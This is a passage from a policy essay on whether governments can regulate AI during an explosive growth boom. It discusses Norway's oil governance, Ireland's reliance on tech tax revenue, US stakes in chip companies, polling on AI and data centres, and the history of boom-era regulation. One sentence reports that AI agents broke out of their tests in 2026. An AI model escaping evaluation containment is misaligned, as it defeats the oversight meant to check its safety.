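This arrangement did not prevent accidents. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized and killed 123 people. Several agencies had shared responsibility for offshore safety, and the government later put the Directorate in overall charge. Dividing work among agencies can protect their independence but also leave gaps in oversight.

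By the early 1980s Statoil, the state oil company, was so large that politicians feared it would become too powerful. In a reform agreed in 1984, they transferred much of its future income directly to the state.

Norway still has a large financial interest in oil. It taxes oil profits at 78%, so if a safety rule costs a company 100 kroner, the state loses 78 in tax and the company's owners lose 22. A high tax therefore gives companies less reason to fight a rule and the government more reason to avoid it.

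Other countries have had mixed results from copying Norway. In *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the three roles worked best where institutions were strong and parties competed for power. Nigeria tried to separate the roles with little success, while Angola did fairly well by leaving most of the work to its national oil company. A country with few experts may do better to keep the roles together, and the same could be true of governments short of AI specialists. But the study mainly measured how well countries developed their oil, so it doesn't show that combining the roles is safe.

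### Ireland and its technology companies

Ireland resembles a country in an AI boom more closely than Norway does, because its windfall comes from taxing private companies that could move elsewhere. Its corporation tax revenue rose from about €7 billion in 2015 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple, and made up more than a quarter of all its tax revenue in 2024. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which monitors the budget, estimated that three companies paid nearly half of the corporation tax. Tax records are confidential, but economists generally assume that the three are Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly.

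Brennan (2026) reported in *We need to be 'weaning ourselves off' corporation tax windfall* that the ESRI, a leading Irish research institute, told the government in September 2026 to wean itself off this windfall. The institute also expected AI investment in Ireland to continue in the near term, which could make it harder for the government to do so.

Ireland has even refused money to protect its appeal to multinationals. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order alongside Apple for eight years and lost.

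EU data protection law usually gives the lead role in an investigation to the country where a company has its main European office. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore supervises Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok on behalf of the whole EU.

Despite the government's dependence on these companies' taxes, the regulator grew. Its budget rose from less than €4 million in 2015 to about €28 million in 2024, or around 25% a year. That was faster than corporation tax revenue grew, and not far below the 30% a year that an AI regulator might have to match. By the end of 2025 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025. In 2024 it also persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' posts, and took X to court over the data used to train its chatbot, Grok.

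But other regulators forced Ireland's commission to impose some of the largest penalties. The commission had proposed no fine in the case that ended with Meta's record €1.2 billion penalty. Regulators from other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, ordered the commission to impose one. In December 2020 the commission proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million, but the board intervened in 2021 and the final fine was €225 million.

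By the end of 2025, Ireland had collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion in fines. Meta and other companies challenged their fines in court.

Critics say the commission is too slow and too lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, though the commission disputed the figure. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems has accused the commission of protecting the companies. In 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the three commissioners.

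This evidence doesn't prove that Ireland went easy on companies to protect its tax revenue. The cases were legally difficult, and the regulator was small when they began. Meta, which received the largest fines, is not thought to be among the top three taxpayers. Apple is thought to be, and it had received no comparable fine by the end of 2025. That could be favouritism, or it could be because Apple relies less on advertising, the subject of several of the biggest cases.

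The European board mattered because its members did not share Ireland's interest in keeping the companies happy. The EU's AI Act goes further by putting general-purpose AI models under the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that collects no corporation tax from the companies. Ireland could still lobby for gentler rules, but it does not control the investigators.

### American stakes in AI and chip companies

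The American government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during President Trump's second term by 1 December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier in the year, the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. Most of the companies are outside AI, but the largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel.

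In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, largely by converting a grant into shares. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the stake was worth $42 billion by the following July. The department has no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the resulting profits. The deal gave the government a large financial interest in Intel but little of the information or control that might have helped it regulate.

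The Commerce Department also licenses exports of advanced chips and houses CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. The same cabinet secretary is responsible for the shares and for rules that affect their value. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* warns of this conflict of interest in export controls, which apply to both Intel and its competitors.

The government can also use its power over a company to obtain shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board papers that became public through a shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to think of the deal to give the government a stake as a negotiation, and the finance chief was warned that "rejection will have consequences". The full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed, but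 if the papers are accurate, the department used its considerable power over Intel to get the stake.

Trump has since raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and senior officials have said his comments should be taken seriously. A stake in Nvidia would create a greater conflict of interest than the Intel stake, because the Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia can export to China.

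The US government already has a financial interest in chip sales to China. PBS News' *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government's stake* reported that in 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, in exchange for 25%. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to allow these sales in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

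The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, as heise online's *AI Chips for China* explains, so the government instead charges an import duty on AI chips bound for China, which are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on the way. Chips that stay in the United States for use in data centres are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold*.

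Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* reported that each sale still needs a Commerce Department licence. If the department refused licences for $10 billion of chips, the government would give up $2.5 billion in duty. Export controls are supposed to stop dangerous sales, but the government earns this duty only when sales go ahead. The duty could discourage some exports by making them less profitable, but it doesn't make an exported chip less dangerous.

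Proposals for public stakes in companies that build AI models are less advanced. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump spoke in June 2026 of making the public partners in the AI revolution. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50%, according to Deutscher (2026) in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other leading AI companies do the same, with the shares going to public investment funds.

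| Arrangement | Who holds the shares or gets the money | Who regulates | Are they separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through export licences | No |
| Duty on chips sold to China | The Treasury | Commerce Department, through export licences | Formally, but the duty is a condition of the sales |
| Possible Nvidia stake | Undecided | Commerce Department, through export licences | Undecided |
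| Proposed 5% of AI companies | One or more public funds | CAISI tests models by agreement but can't compel companies | Undecided |

### The case for public stakes

The best argument for governments owning shares in AI companies is that they would capture gains that taxes miss when the companies reinvest their profits and other owners hold on to their shares. A government would gain as soon as its shares rose in value. For example, a 5% stake in a company worth $900 billion is worth $45 billion. If the company's value grew by 30% a year and it issued no new shares, the stake would be worth about $620 billion after ten years, even if the company never paid tax.

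Even a small stake could pay for a great deal of oversight. A $45 billion fund that spent 3% each year would provide $1.35 billion annually, more than 120 times CAISI's current budget.

The added conflict of interest might also be modest. A government that taxes profits at 21% already receives 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit, and a 5% stake would raise its share to about 25 cents. CSIS says public investment can also strengthen industries that matter for national security and earn a return for taxpayers, and cites the rescue of American carmakers after 2008 as an example.

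But a small stake wouldn't replace many people's wages. If a fund spent 3% of that $620 billion each year, it could give each American only about $55. Supporting people who had lost their jobs would take much larger stakes in many companies. With a 50% stake, the government would gain about 60 cents from each extra dollar of profit. A strict rule would therefore cost the government more as the public's share of the gains grew.

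### Designs that reduce the conflict

A government could put its shares in a fund created by the legislature and run by managers who don't answer to the department that writes the rules. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has compared the US government's stakes in companies to Norway's fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025). The comparison is weak, partly because, as LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* points out, legislators authorised the Norwegian fund and it is open to scrutiny. Roytburg found that several agencies hold the American stakes, with no single public list. Congress gave the 2008 financial rescue fund its own inspector general and an oversight panel, but the current stakes have neither.

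The fund could also sell some of its AI shares and buy a wide range of others. If a new rule reduced the value of AI companies by 20%, a fund that owned nothing else would lose 20%, while a fund with a tenth of its money in AI would lose about 2%. But the public would gain less from an AI boom, so this works best for a government that values a steady income more than the largest possible share of AI's profits.

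Paying the fund's income directly to citizens, as Alaska does with some of its oil wealth, would give voters a reason to watch how it was managed. It could also turn them against any rule that reduced their payments.

A government that mainly wants information and control doesn't need a share of the profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which carries power over certain company decisions but no ordinary ownership stake. A similar share in an AI company could let a safety regulator see test results or delay a release without earning anything from the company's sales. Legislators could instead grant the same powers by statute, which would also cover companies that had never made a deal with the government.

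Governments should be most wary of charging for individual permissions, as the United States does with chip sales to China. An ordinary profits tax also brings in less when officials block a sale, but it doesn't make payment a condition of approval.

Any of these protections would last longer if set by law than by a department's own orders. The separation of offshore leasing from safety lasted about 15 years, because one interior secretary had created it by order and another could end it the same way. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how they would use the government's stakes after the 2028 election, so the stakes may outlast the officials who acquired them.

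## Does prosperity make the public want more regulation?

Even a government with plenty of revenue and no shares in AI companies might not regulate them unless voters wanted it to. American voters wanted new rules during the long boom of the 1960s, when most of them were getting richer, and business regained its influence after growth slowed in the 1970s. But prosperity isn't the only thing that makes voters want regulation. In 2026 most Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, although many are pessimistic about the economy.

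### Vogel's argument

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business loses political influence when the public takes growth for granted and regains it when the public starts to worry. Scholars disagreed about whether business power changes much at all. Vogel's *The new political science of corporate power* (1987) described two camps. One sees business as an interest group like any other, whose influence depends on the economy and public opinion. The other sees it as a kind of private government with a permanently privileged position. Growth can weaken business's political influence only if the first camp is at least partly right.

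Suppose a carmaker warns that a safety rule will cost jobs. People are more likely to believe the warning when factories are closing than when they expect the economy to keep growing whatever Congress does. If they expect growth, they can ignore the warning and pay a little more for a safer car. Prosperity can also make companies complacent. *Fluctuating Fortunes*, Waldman's review of Vogel's book, describes the business lobby of about 1960 as sleepy and reliant on its ties with a few powerful lawmakers.

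The American economy grew by more than 4% a year in the 1960s, and Congress then passed more business regulation than it had in decades.

| Year | Law | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Let the federal government set safety standards for cars |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act amendments | Ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years |
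| 1970 | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Created a federal agency, OSHA, to inspect workplaces |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Required factories to get a permit before discharging waste into rivers |
| 1972 | Consumer Product Safety Act | Created a commission that could ban dangerous goods |
| 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Let the government demand tests of chemicals and restrict them |

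An early turning point was the news that General Motors had hired a detective to spy on Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had attacked the safety of its cars. The company's president apologised to Nader at a congressional hearing in 1966, and politicians realised that voters cared about such issues. By 1970 President Nixon, a Republican, was competing with the Democrats in Congress to look more environmentalist. He created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that December. The clean air bill grew stricter week by week as it moved through Congress, and the Senate's first vote on it was 73 to 0.

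The United States was in recession for most of 1970, and unemployment had reached about 6% by the time Nixon signed the clean air and workplace safety laws. Vogel argues that long-term expectations matter more than the state of the economy in a particular year. After a decade of growth, most Americans assumed the downturn would soon pass.

That confidence ended with the oil embargo of 1973 and the stagnation that followed. According to Kirkus Reviews (1989), companies responded by hiring many more lobbyists and forming political action committees, which collect money for candidates. In 1977 Congress postponed the deadlines for cleaner cars. In 1978 the House rejected a new consumer protection agency, although both chambers had voted for one three years earlier. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, ordered agencies to show that the benefits of major rules exceeded their costs. The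 EPA's staff fell from about 13,000 in 1980 to under 11,000 in 1983.

The United Auto Workers was the largest donor to the first Earth Day in 1970 and supported strict limits on car exhaust. By 1977, with jobs in danger, it was lobbying alongside the carmakers to delay those limits.

The mid-1980s provide a smaller test. As the economy recovered, business again lost some political influence. In 1986 Congress raised corporate taxes and greatly enlarged the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. By 1987 the EPA had more staff than in 1980.

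This evidence still covers only one country over about 25 years, and growth was not the only thing that changed. Television showed people pollution and the civil rights movement, and a large, well-educated generation reached voting age. The toxic substances law doesn't fit the theory neatly, because Congress passed it three years after the embargo, though it had been debating such a law since 1971.

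Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* offers a related explanation that doesn't depend on prosperity. Smith studied postwar lawmaking and found that when businesses unite behind a position, they lose in Congress unless the public agrees with them. The issues that unite companies, such as pollution and tax rates, also attract the most press coverage, so voters can follow them and punish politicians who side with business. On this view, growth helps regulators only if it changes public opinion.

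Explosive growth could make voters feel that they can afford strict rules. If a rule reduced growth from 30% to 27% a year, the economy would be about 11 times as large after ten years instead of 14. Many voters might accept losing a fifth of output in return for safety, but only if they believed the estimate. In the 1960s growth came from many industries, so Congress could regulate carmakers without much risk to the boom. An AI boom would depend on the companies that the government wanted to regulate, and they could warn voters that a strict rule would end it.

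### Does growth change people's values?

In his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the economist Benjamin Friedman argues more broadly that growth usually makes a society more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy. He defines growth as "a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens", which is much narrower than a rise in GDP.

Friedman reasons that people judge their incomes against their own past and against other people's. If most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about whether their neighbours are catching up, and can be more generous. The effect depends on continuing improvement, because people soon get used to any level of comfort. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, he accepts that higher incomes don't make people much happier in the long run, but argues that markets tend to produce tolerance and generosity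 as long as they raise living standards for most of the population.

Friedman's evidence is mainly historical. In the United States, for example, the growth that resumed in the mid-1890s accompanied the reforms of the Progressive Era, and the postwar boom accompanied the civil rights laws. The Great Depression is an obvious exception, because the country's worst slump produced the New Deal. *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), a review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* that shares the book's title, argues that the book overreaches and that some of its evidence is unconvincing. Valuing fairness and tolerance is also different from wanting more regulation.

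The political scientist Ronald Inglehart measured changing values more directly, using surveys in which Western Europeans chose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called people who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". In 1970 materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one across six countries. By the mid-2000s the groups were about equal. Postmaterialists were more likely to support environmental causes, so the change probably increased demand for some kinds of regulation.

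But this change took more than thirty years and came mostly from younger people replacing older ones. Inglehart thought that people form their basic values while growing up, and that those who grow up in comfort worry less about money for the rest of their lives. A child who was ten when explosive growth began would first vote eight years later, when the economy was about eight times as large. Nearly all the other voters would have grown up before the boom. Generational change would therefore come too late to influence the first AI laws.

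Unemployment can affect opinion much faster. *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), by the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, compared American states as the economy weakened. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, higher unemployment was associated with less belief that global warming was happening and less support for action against it. In California, when a county's unemployment rose, fewer residents named the environment as the most important issue.

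Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz cast doubt on this explanation in 2017. They surveyed the same people before and after the worst of the recession, and found that concern about climate change had fallen whether or not a person's finances or local economy had got worse. They thought a change in what politicians were saying was a more likely cause.

Even if Kahn and Kotchen are right, unemployment might have the opposite effect on opinion about AI. People often see environmental rules as a threat to jobs, but someone who has lost a job to AI, or expects to, may see AI rules as a way to protect jobs. An AI boom that raised unemployment could therefore increase support for regulating AI while reducing support for other regulation.

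### Was it war rather than growth?

The period after 1945 is the best example of governments becoming larger and more active during a long boom. But the boom followed the Second World War, which may have done more than economic growth to enlarge the state.

In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British government spending had grown in steps, from about 12% of national output before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s and about 37% in 1955. They argued that in peacetime voters have a fixed idea of how much tax is tolerable, which limits spending even if they would like better services. A war makes them accept much higher taxes. When it ends, taxes fall only part of the way back, and the government spends the difference on other things. Wars also make governments aware of problems they had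 overlooked.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied top tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries. They found that mass conscription was enough to produce very high rates, but neither democracy nor high inequality was. They argue that when the state forced ordinary men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, it seemed fair to tax the owners more. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944.

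If these explanations are right, explosive growth would not by itself persuade people to accept higher taxes or a larger government. Modern warfare would not do much to persuade them either, since it relies less on mass armies. Mass unemployment might create a similar demand for fairness if people thought the government had helped AI companies at their expense. But losing a job to a machine differs somewhat from being drafted, because the government doesn't order the job loss.

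War explains postwar taxes better than it explains postwar regulation. The United States created the EPA 25 years after the Second World War ended. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet it set up its environmental protection agency in 1967 and built one of the world's largest welfare states. Japan, which was growing much faster than either country, tightened its pollution laws in 1970.

Growth also made wartime taxes easier to keep. American federal revenue rose from about 7% of GDP in 1940 to about 17% in 1960. A family whose income doubles while its tax rate rises from 7% to 17% still has 78% more to spend. War may have persuaded people to accept the new taxes, and rising incomes then gave them less reason to demand their repeal.

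### Who gained from postwar growth?

That explanation depends on most families getting richer, which they did. The median American family's inflation-adjusted income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, and the incomes of the poorest fifth grew at least as fast as those of the richest fifth. Few people had to choose between accepting a new rule and paying their bills.

Workers were also organised. In the mid-1950s about a third of American employees belonged to a union, compared with about a tenth today. Unions could pressure companies by striking, and they used members' dues to campaign for laws. The steelworkers' union and the main union federation did much to bring about the workplace safety law of 1970, which gave workers the right to request an inspection.

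Scholars disagree about how much unions and the government restrained business. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance*, disputes an influential account that they kept corporate leaders moderate until around 1980, and argues that corporations dominated throughout. Even so, the unions' support for the safety and clean air laws mattered, and it is hard to see who would replace them in an AI boom.

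If AI's gains went to capital, most of these conditions would disappear. In the imaginary economy where wages stay at 60 while output grows by 30% a year, the workers' share of output falls from 60% to about 4% in ten years. By Friedman's definition, this economy has grown only if most people own a good deal of capital or the government redistributes some of the income. Strikes would also achieve little if employers could replace the strikers with AI.

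People could still vote and would have good reason to be angry, so they might demand more regulation than postwar voters did. But they would be asking for protection from the boom, while voters in the 1960s felt secure enough to pay for cleaner air. A frightened public may also care more about keeping jobs than about testing models for rarer and more serious dangers.

### What Americans want in 2026

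The present boom is much smaller than explosive growth would be, but it gives some idea of how the public might react. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

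In a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and weren't asked how much growth they would give up for safety. Most also thought it very important to grow the economy.

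Vogel's theory doesn't explain these attitudes well, because Americans are not taking prosperity for granted. Marquette Law School (2026) found in July that 69% expected inflation to rise over the next year. The boom also hasn't steadily increased the demand for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

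Opposition to new data centres nearby did rise between the two Annenberg surveys, from 49% to 61% in about four months. Politico's July poll, conducted by Public First, found a similar change. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that 41% in that poll opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, while support fell from 37% to 24%. Opposition rose from 33% to 53% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. Support among Trump voters also fell, from 45% to 34%, according to the technology news site BTW.

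Other polls found even more opposition. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). A Heatmap Pro poll in August found that three-quarters of registered voters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The wording and the choice of answers probably explain some of the difference, since about a third of Politico's respondents neither supported nor opposed a nearby data centre. Many people are also unsure what they think of data centres, according to Kennedy's report for the Pew Research Center, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

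People seem to object mainly to burdens they would bear themselves. *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals* (Wiederkehr, 2026) reports that most Americans believe data centres raise their electricity bills and deplete the water supply. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 77% of voters were concerned about higher bills, and the same share worried about taxpayer subsidies and about deals made without public input. ARI campaigns for AI regulation, but its results are consistent with the other polls. The worry about subsidies resembles the wartime complaint that Scheve and Stasavage describe, that the government is helping the rich at everyone else's expense.

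According to NationofChange, more than 530 counties and towns have restricted or banned data centres. New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium, and Texas has paused permits for large data centres. Nearly half of the respondents to Politico's poll said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who proposed a moratorium in their state.

Local restrictions on data centres may slow the AI industry without giving any agency the staff or legal authority to oversee it. A county that rejects a data centre learns nothing about the models that would have run there, and the company can build somewhere else. People who oppose data centres also don't always want national rules. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in July that most voters didn't want one nearby but didn't want Congress to get involved either.

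Opinion could also soften if more people benefited from AI. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month said it would harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The difference remained after adjusting for party, age, education and income, though people who already like AI may use it more. Heavy users opposed local data centres about as much as everyone else.

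It seems that either party could gain by offering stricter AI rules, as Nixon and the Democrats both tried to do on the environment in 1970. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of it. But AI companies can spend heavily on elections, whereas business was poorly organised when Congress passed the laws of the 1960s.

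### Could the reaction be disorderly?

Public pressure could also produce bad rules. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that rapid change could bring a backlash that governments cannot direct. He compares AI to nuclear power, which looked unstoppable in the 1950s but lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Leicht expects resistance from workers as well. American dockworkers have blocked the automation of ports, although there are few of them and everyone else would benefit greatly. AI threatens office workers, who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. Many other people may be frightened by how quickly the world is changing, and they don't much trust the government or technology companies to reassure them. Leicht thinks a politician could use this fear to win support for almost any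 demand, including some that have little to do with AI. If one party becomes closely associated with AI companies, the other may punish those companies with new rules when it returns to power, whether or not the rules make AI safer.

The 2026 polls partly support this. Opposition to data centres rose fastest among Democrats while a Republican president was promoting AI, and Public First's head of polling told Politico that it was rare to see political attitudes change so quickly. The comparison with dockworkers is weaker. Dockworkers can close a port by refusing to work, but most office workers have no union, and an employer that has already replaced them doesn't need them back, so their power would come mainly from voting.

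Nuclear power is also a less straightforward example than Leicht suggests. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Congress had set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four years before the accident, so engineers already had the legal authority to turn public alarm into detailed safety rules. CAISI has little money and no such authority. Unless Congress gave it that authority and much more money, a sudden backlash would probably lead to more bans on data centres, because local governments already have the power to impose them.

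## Are rules passed during booms or after crashes?

The public can want regulation for years before a legislature acts. In finance, governments have usually loosened the rules during booms and tightened them after crashes. AI is a partial exception, because California, New York and Illinois passed laws on advanced AI during the present boom and before any serious accident. But the first two laws lost their most demanding provisions before they were enacted, and American officials had few powers to respond when AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026.

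### Why reform may need a crisis

A country can put off a reform that everyone knows it needs. In *Why are stabilizations delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain such delays as a war of attrition. For example, when a government has a large deficit, taxes have to rise, but each group wants the others to pay most of the increase, so each waits for someone else to give in.

Suppose closing the deficit costs 100, and the group that gives in first pays 75 while the other pays 25. Winning is then worth 50. If each month of delay costs a group 2, it should hold out as long as it sees more than a 4% chance that the other group will give in that month. If a crisis raises the cost of delay to 10 a month, that chance must be above 20%, so one of the groups gives in sooner.

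Drazen and Grilli (1990) conclude in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* that a period of very high inflation can leave a country better off by ending such a dispute. In their model, measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as linking wages to prices, delay the reform and leave people no better off on average.

Explosive growth might have the same effect as those measures. If most incomes were rising, each side would notice little harm from a long argument over who should pay for AI safety, and larger AI profits would give each side more to gain by holding out. However, the model assumes that everyone wants the deficit closed and disagrees only about who pays, whereas many people doubt that AI needs strict rules at all.

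In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argues that a crisis is only one of several things that lead to reform. Officials have to recognise a problem, someone has to have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood has to favour action. When all three come together, a reform window opens, usually briefly, and a persistent advocate can get the proposal through.

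Governments can pass reforms without an economic slump, as the United States did with drug law in 1962, when its economy grew by about 6%. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies, and his bill was in trouble when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused thousands of birth defects. Within months Congress passed a law that made companies prove that new drugs worked. The law covered effectiveness, even though thalidomide's problem was safety, because Kefauver's proposal was ready.

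### The case for reform in good times

Growth can also make reform less painful, because people who lose income from a reform recover sooner. Suppose a new rule cuts a group's income by 10%. If that income then grows by 3% a year, it takes about three and a half years to recover. At 30% a year, it takes less than five months. A government with rising revenue can also afford to compensate the losers directly.

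*Reform Doesn't Have to Cost Votes* (Furceri, Ostry and Papageorgiou, 2019), by three economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), advises governments to pass reforms when the economy is strong. It also recommends acting soon after an election, so that voters have time to see the benefits before the next one.

### Evidence from many countries

Allan Drazen and William Easterly tested the crisis theory in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), using data from many countries. If reform requires a severe crisis, countries in severe trouble should later do better than countries in moderate trouble. They found this pattern for extreme inflation and extreme black-market prices of foreign currency, but not for budget deficits, current account deficits or falling output.

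Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies every year from 1973 to 1996 on how far they had freed their financial systems from government control. In more than three-quarters of cases, an economy's score did not change from one year to the next. The chance of a large reform was 9.7% during a balance of payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, and 3.1% otherwise. During a banking crisis it was 2.6%, compared with 5.5% otherwise, and the chance that the government would take back some control rose from 2.3% to 9.5%. *The political economy of financial reform* re-examined these results with a different statistical method and found that some did not hold.

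Later work is more critical of the theory that crises lead to reform. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, found that crises tend to coincide with slower structural reform. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* discusses evidence that political crises lead to reform but economic crises don't.

*Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of how voters respond, covers reforms in finance, trade, product markets and labour markets in 90 countries between 1973 and 2014, along with elections in 66 democracies. A major reform in an election year reduced the governing parties' vote share by about 2.7 percentage points on average, and by about 4 points if the economy was weak. Reforms earlier in the term did not reduce it overall, but their effect also depended on the economy. For changes of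 average size, governing parties lost about 2.2 points in a typical recession and gained about 4.7 in a typical expansion. The pattern was the same whether the government had loosened or tightened regulation.

Alesina and colleagues think voters judge a reform by the state of the economy at the time, even though the benefits of loosening regulation take almost four years to appear. Yet governments carried out most reforms during recessions, when voters were most likely to punish them. Governments often seem to wait until events force them to act. An AI boom could therefore give politicians a good chance to pass rules with little risk of losing votes, but little reason to do so.

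These studies mostly count deregulation as reform, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. When a government tightens control of its banks after a crisis, Abiad and Mody record a reversal, although people who want stricter rules would call it reform. The index that Alesina and colleagues use makes an exception for bank supervision, scoring a country as more liberal if it requires banks to hold enough capital and has an independent supervisor. Those rules are the closest equivalent in the data to AI safety oversight. Because the index counts them as liberalization, its results for "tightening" are weak evidence of how voters would react to such oversight.

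### Finance loosens and tightens

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) examined ten famous financial booms and crashes from 1720 to the 2008 crisis. In almost every case, governments loosened rules or supervision as the boom grew, then tightened them after the crash.

The first case is the South Sea Bubble, a frenzy of share buying in England. The Bubble Act of 1720 banned new companies from selling shares without Parliament's permission. Parliament repealed the act in 1825 under heavy lobbying, at the height of the next bubble. Many members had money in the booming companies. The market crashed within the year, and another round of reform followed.

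Governments in these booms often praised free markets while subsidising credit, and politicians grew close to bankers. After the crash, voters usually threw out the ruling party, and its successor passed new laws and created new agencies. The American government has supported AI in somewhat similar ways, giving the industry generous tax deductions and buying shares in chip companies.

Regulators' resources also tended to stagnate or shrink during booms and grow after crashes. Staffing at American financial regulators jumped when hundreds of savings banks failed in the late 1980s. It then fell almost continuously, and by the mid-2000s, at the height of the housing boom, it had returned to its level of twenty years earlier. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, stopped growing in real terms during the technology boom of the late 1990s and rose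 rapidly after the crash. Japan's finance ministry also lost staff during the country's boom in the 1980s.

Ireland's financial regulator kept spending more on staff before 2008, but the government openly favoured "light-touch" regulation, and the banks failed anyway. This is a reason not to judge an AI regulator by its budget alone.

Dagher chose booms that ended in disaster, which probably exaggerates the pattern. His ten cases would not include a government that kept strict rules during a boom and so avoided a crash. Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s also fits the pattern poorly. The country deregulated its banks, but supervision did not weaken, which Dagher attributes to good government and low corruption.

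The American laws on cars and pollution from the 1960s don't fit the pattern, but they did not threaten the boom itself. Limits on lending do threaten a financial boom, and limits on AI might threaten an AI boom.

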